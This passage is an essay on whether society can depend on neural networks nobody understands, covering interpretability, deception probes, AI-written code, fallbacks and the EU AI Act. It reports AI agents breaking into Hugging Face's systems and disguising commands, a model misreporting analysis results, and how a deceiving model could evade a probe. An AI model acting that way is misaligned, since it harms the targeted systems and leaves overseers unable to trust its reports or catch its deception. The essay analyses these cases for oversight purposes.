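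Pragmatists reply that complete understanding may come too late or not at all. Lillicrap and Kording's argument that trained networks have no short description supports them, as do some practical results. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted during a task. On a test of whether it would admit to an invented software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. They had changed the model's behaviour and identified much of the reason without fully understanding the network.

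The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that success on a substitute task may not carry over to the real problem. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and say it is not yet clear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures. The warning about false confidence also applies to ambitious researchers while their account of a network is incomplete.

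How much people need to understand about a model depends on what they want to conclude. They can find some of its deceptive actions using only a reading that is right often enough to be worth following up. They need to know much more about the model to conclude that it has no deceptive plans, because they have to know what the reading could miss.

Suppose a probe flags 99% of deceptive actions and 1% of honest ones, and one action in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million actions, it will flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones. About 99% of the flags would be false alarms, but the probe would still be a great help because reviewers would have about 10,000 actions to examine instead of a million. However, the 99% detection rate comes from deceptive actions that researchers already knew about. If the model began to deceive people in a way that produced different activations,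 the probe might miss all of it, and reviewers would see only the usual false alarms.

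## Whether a society could depend on systems nobody understands

The best available methods still leave most of a neural network unexplained. People who would depend on such networks anyway can reply that societies already depend on many systems that work although no individual could explain them from end to end, such as the electricity grid, the banking system and the food supply.

A society depends on a system, such as electricity, when it cannot switch it off without serious harm. Dependence in this sense goes further than reliance, since a sailor who relies on a storm forecast today can ignore it tomorrow. A society that depends on a system therefore has to consider what will happen when the system is wrong or stops working, as well as how often it is right.

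### Technology that outgrew its builders

Arbesman (2016), in *Tech’s Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, argues that even the people who build and maintain modern technology often can no longer fully understand it. He repeats a story about a visitor to a particle accelerator in Strasbourg in 1977, who asked whether anyone understood the whole machine. One of its scientists said nobody did. Software has since made many machines far more complicated. On 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. People suspected a cyberattack, but Arbesman thinks faulty software that no one fully understood was the more likely cause.

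Arbesman expects more such days but is hopeful that people can cope with them. In *Overcomplicated*, the book the essay comes from, he argues that complex technology behaves more like the natural world than like a mathematical model. He therefore recommends studying it as biologists study living things, and becoming comfortable with systems that we will never completely understand.

Later events on 8 July give some support to his optimism. The stock exchange traced its problem to a software update, United blamed a faulty router, and both were working again the same day. Meanwhile, investors could still trade shares listed there on other exchanges. People could repair each system without understanding all of it, because they understood the part that had failed.

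### Wolfram's comparison with nature

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram takes the comparison with nature further in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He imagines AI systems running much of the world in ways that people cannot readily predict, and points out that people have always lived with the same unpredictability in the weather.

His argument depends on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to run it. A clock is reducible. To find out where the hour hand will be in 1,000 hours, we can divide 1,000 by 12 and move the hand forward by the remainder, four hours, without following it through 83 full turns.

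Rule 30, one of Wolfram's examples of an apparently irreducible process, colours rows of cells black or white. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and the ones to its upper left and upper right. If the upper-left cell is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the upper-left cell is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. A child could apply this rule, but if we start with one black cell, the pattern soon looks random, and nobody knows a formula for the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row.

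Wolfram concludes that we can't guarantee that a sufficiently powerful AI system will never do anything bad, because we can't foresee everything it will do. Using a second AI system to look ahead would not solve the problem because, as Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?*, AI can't find a shortcut through an irreducible process either. But he thinks every irreducible process has some features that people can predict, just as we know in January that July will be warmer. He suggests that we find such features in AI systems and arrange our civilisation so that the remaining surprises do not fundamentally matter.

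But irreducibility does not explain why we fail to understand most trained networks. Wolfram notes that data usually passes through a network only once to produce an output, which is too short a calculation to be irreducible. We can run the storm model and see every step, but we don't know what the steps mean. His argument applies better to systems that repeatedly use their own output, such as language models that write long chains of reasoning, or to many systems that react to one another.

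Depending on nature was also harder than the comparison suggests. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, many from infections that nobody could explain. Far fewer die now, partly because people learned what causes infections. Wolfram concedes that we may find AI harder to live with than nature, because our bodies and senses evolved alongside nature for a very long time and AI is new.

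Unlike nature, a trained network has been optimised towards a goal. Training adjusts it to do well on whatever its developers measure, so its faults may end up in things they do not measure. Penalising a network for what a probe finds inside it may also make the network harder to read, whereas a river does not become harder to read because people dislike high water levels. Bacteria are a partial exception, since they evolve resistance to the drugs we use against them, and they show how difficult it is to control something that changes in response to our defences.

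### What people understand together

An airliner has millions of parts, and no engineer understands them all. But one specialist understands the turbine blades, another understands the flight-control software, and each can look up what the other parts require in written specifications. Together, they can work out what would happen if the air were colder or an engine failed.

Understanding shared among many people can still have gaps. Boeing gave its 737 Max software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had not told pilots about the software before the first crash. But people had designed each part for a purpose and could explain it, so investigators could trace the fault from the sensor through the software to the tail,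 and Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors.

Nobody could assemble a similar account of a large neural network, even with the help of everyone who worked on it. Its engineers understand the training program, and chip designers understand the computer. Interpretability researchers may understand a few of the network's internal patterns. But no specialist can explain what most of the weights contribute, because no one designed them for separate purposes. If the network misjudges a certain kind of storm, its developers can train it on more such storms and test it again. This may well work, but they will not know whether the same fault affects forecasts they did not test.

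We already depend on things no individual understands, but this shows only that a society can depend on a system if its members collectively understand its parts. It could still be unsafe to depend on a system whose parts nobody understands.

### Who can take responsibility

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that this difference creates a problem for a widely accepted account of how scientists depend on one another. Most research now comes from teams in which no member could check all the work. A biologist who cannot follow her colleague's statistics has to trust him. On this account, trust requires someone who can take responsibility. A broken clock may disappoint the biologist, but it does not betray her trust as a colleague would by inventing data.

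Scientists can use instruments they do not understand because they trust the people who made them, just as we trust a bridge's engineers when we cross it. Koskinen argues that this kind of trust isn't possible with an opaque network, since even its developers cannot fully grasp how it reaches its results. Scientists can still rely on the network, but nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it.

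One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the network as a single "extended agent", with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers think that a familiar tool can become part of a person's mind like this. Koskinen is doubtful, because a scientist could explain how an ordinary instrument works, or ask its makers, but could do neither with an opaque network. She argues that philosophers have not yet explained how depending on such networks fits with the trust that science needs, though she does not conclude that scientists should give them up. She also sees no problem when a network only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means.

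Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, although they can't follow what goes on in the child's brain. Researchers do not know exactly how their own minds reach conclusions either, and Peters finds it absurd to conclude that they cannot take responsibility for their work. He thinks it is enough for developers to design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Independent auditors could then check it. He also warns that Koskinen's stricter standard could give companies an excuse for their products' failures.

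Peters is right that a company should not escape liability because its product is opaque. But the example of the child shows why liability is not enough. Parents who pay for a broken window may still be unable to promise that their son will not break another. A bridge engineer can say in advance how much weight the bridge will carry, and why. A society that depends on a system needs this kind of assurance as well as someone to pay for the damage. Developers of opaque networks can offer test results instead, but these are weak evidence about rare failures and new conditions.

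His comparison with researchers' minds is also less helpful than it looks. Koskinen points out that scientists have to justify their claims publicly, whatever thoughts led to them. Peters answers that these justifications may be rationalisations, and that programs can produce similar explanations for a network's results. But a rationalisation can still be a good argument, which other scientists can check without knowing how its author thought of it. A network that only predicts a protein's shape gives them no argument to check.

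### Intellectual debt

People sometimes use a drug for decades before anyone understands how it works, as they did with aspirin. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they adopt an answer because it works and put off learning why. This debt can be worthwhile, and Zittrain thinks it would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug merely because its mechanism is unknown. He is more worried that machine learning lets people take on such debt in almost every field at once.

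Separate gaps in our understanding can become dangerous in combination. Suppose doctors have 20 drugs that work in unknown ways. These drugs can be given in 190 pairs, and in more than a million combinations of two or more. Researchers cannot test all of these, so doctors discover some harmful interactions only after patients have taken the drugs. Someone who understood how each drug worked could at least guess which combinations to test first.

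Programs can interact badly even when each is very simple. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest new copy of a book about flies on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. One seller's program set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have had to buy it. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so a $100 book would cost more than $1 million after 39 rounds.

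Each program would have passed a test in which the other seller's price stayed the same. Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices because each rule was a single multiplication. He would have had a much harder time with two neural networks that also responded to the season, the customer and a hundred other sellers.

Errors can also spread between organisations. Suppose an insurer uses one network to estimate flood risk, a bank's network uses the insurer's prices to set mortgage rates, and a city's network uses house prices to recommend where to build flood defences. If the first network underestimates the risk in a flood-prone district, insurance and mortgages there will be too cheap, and house prices may rise. The city's planners would not know that their figures partly depend on the insurer's mistake. If all three networks were opaque, nobody could find the mistake by examining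 any one of them.

Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where people have adopted unexplained answers, and giving independent researchers access to the data and programs behind the widely used ones. These measures would help the city's planners trace the mistake and help researchers decide what to investigate first. But they would not explain any of the answers, and no record could list all the ways the systems might affect one another.

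### Code that nobody has time to read

Software companies are already relying on code that their engineers may not fully understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

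These are Anthropic's own figures about a product it sells, and it warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain in productivity. They are a better measure of how much there is to read. Engineers who once wrote every line themselves would now have to read eight times as much to know their code equally well. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic expects that human review could become the bottleneck. It already has Claude check proposed changes, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. But when Claude checks its own code, it may overlook the mistakes it made while writing.

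*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached its target, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

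Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes. This is good evidence that the code was not getting obviously worse, and some of the silent approvals may have been sensible. But it does not show that anyone still understood the code, because a team can lose its understanding without any change in these figures until something breaks that the AI cannot repair.

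*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured understanding more directly. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and another with the help of a language model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The programs were very small and participants searched them soon after writing them, so the experiment does not show how large the difference would be after a year of work on a system with millions of lines.

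Developers did not fully understand their systems before AI either. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that they have long copied solutions from websites and used libraries they did not fully understand. But somebody had usually written that code and might be able to explain it, while generated code may never have had such a person.

Generated code is still much easier to understand than the network that produced it, because it is written in a language programmers can read. A company could recover its understanding by giving people enough time to read the code, but *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accept working code before they understand it, and later ask AI to repair it because they cannot repair it themselves. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), developers who lose their understanding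 in this way may come to depend on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate. It recommends that reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as whether the code works. Reviewers would need time for this, and those in He and colleagues' study had twice as many changes to review.

### What investigators could reconstruct

After a system fails, people can also try to work out what it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about what the three investigators could not find out.

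The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. From these, they could reconstruct how the agents had found one another, which agent had assigned much of the work, and how the attack had developed from day to day. They estimated that roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. By tracing a sample of 100 messages back to their senders, they also estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

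The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and in about 7% of them, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the disguises the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better ones that had left no trace.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

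Good records therefore let the investigators establish much of what the agents did. The records were less reliable evidence of why the agents did it, because an agent's written reasoning may not describe what determined its actions. To use the records in the time available, the investigators also had to depend on another system that nobody understands.

### Fallbacks and human skill

A society can take precautions without first understanding the systems it depends on. The most obvious is to keep a working fallback. Forecasting centres, for example, still run physics-based models beside their learned ones and can switch to them if the learned ones stop working. But a fallback has to be able to do enough of the work. If AI has doubled a company's software output, its programmers could at best maintain half that output without it, and probably less at first, because they would have to read code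 that none of them had written.

A fallback protects mainly against failures that people notice. If a medical program begins to miss one kind of tumour, the hospital will keep using it until somebody notices, even if an excellent alternative is available. The hospital could run both methods on some patients and compare the results, but it would have to keep paying for both.

People have to keep the skills they need to take over when an automated system fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

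Some evidence suggests that doctors lose skills in a similar way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The patients and the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

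Loss of skill is not inevitable. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments in which people who let a tool remember things for them did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people were warned about the test. A clinic could similarly tell doctors that they will regularly work without AI. But practice cannot preserve a skill that people never had. No biologist could take over from AlphaFold, and laboratories could replace only a small part of its work with experiments.

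### Shared failures and limits on decisions

A second system offers little protection if it fails together with the first. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airports. A backup computer was no help if it had received the same update.

Two systems that each fail once in 100 cases, for unrelated reasons, will both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If both also need the same data source, which fails once in 1,000 cases, they will both fail in about 11 cases in 10,000, and about 10 of those 11 failures will come from the data source. An engineer who made the two systems ten times more reliable but kept the shared data source would only reduce the joint failures from about 11 to about 10 in 10,000.

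Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Testers can look for shared errors in this way when they know the right answers. But even if two opaque systems fail separately in tests, testers cannot be sure that they will do so in new conditions, because they do not know what either system relies on.

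Limiting what a single system may decide reduces the damage from a mistake, even if nobody can explain the mistake. American stock exchanges, for instance, stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. The halt applies whether the cause is a faulty program or bad news, and it gives people time to find out which.

Limits on what a program can do without approval work less well against many small mistakes. Suppose a bank lets a program approve loans of up to €10,000 without asking anyone. If the program makes the same mistake with 10,000 applicants, the bank could wrongly lend €100 million without any single loan exceeding the limit. The bank would also need to limit the total the program can lend. Any limit strict enough to prevent most harmful decisions will also sometimes prevent a good one, such as an urgent order to close a flooded road.

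### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some precautions. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include many in recruitment, education, lending and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limitations, recognise that they may be inclined to trust it too much, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

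For many of these systems, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them. The organisation has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain how the network's weights produced the output, which it usually could not do.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

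These duties should help when an overseer can recognise a mistake or an affected person can point one out. If a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan mainly because of her debts, and she has none, she can challenge the decision. The duties also make someone answerable for the system, which meets part of Peters's demand. But the law cannot give an overseer knowledge that nobody has. If a recruitment network rejects good candidates because of a pattern in their CVs that no one has noticed, each rejection may look reasonable to the overseer. If she has to check 400 applications in an eight-hour day, she also has only 72 seconds for each.

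Many systems that scientists use fall outside these rules. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and its list of high-risk uses does not include weather forecasting. A European weather service could therefore shut down its physics-based model and dismiss everyone who understood it without breaking the high-risk rules.
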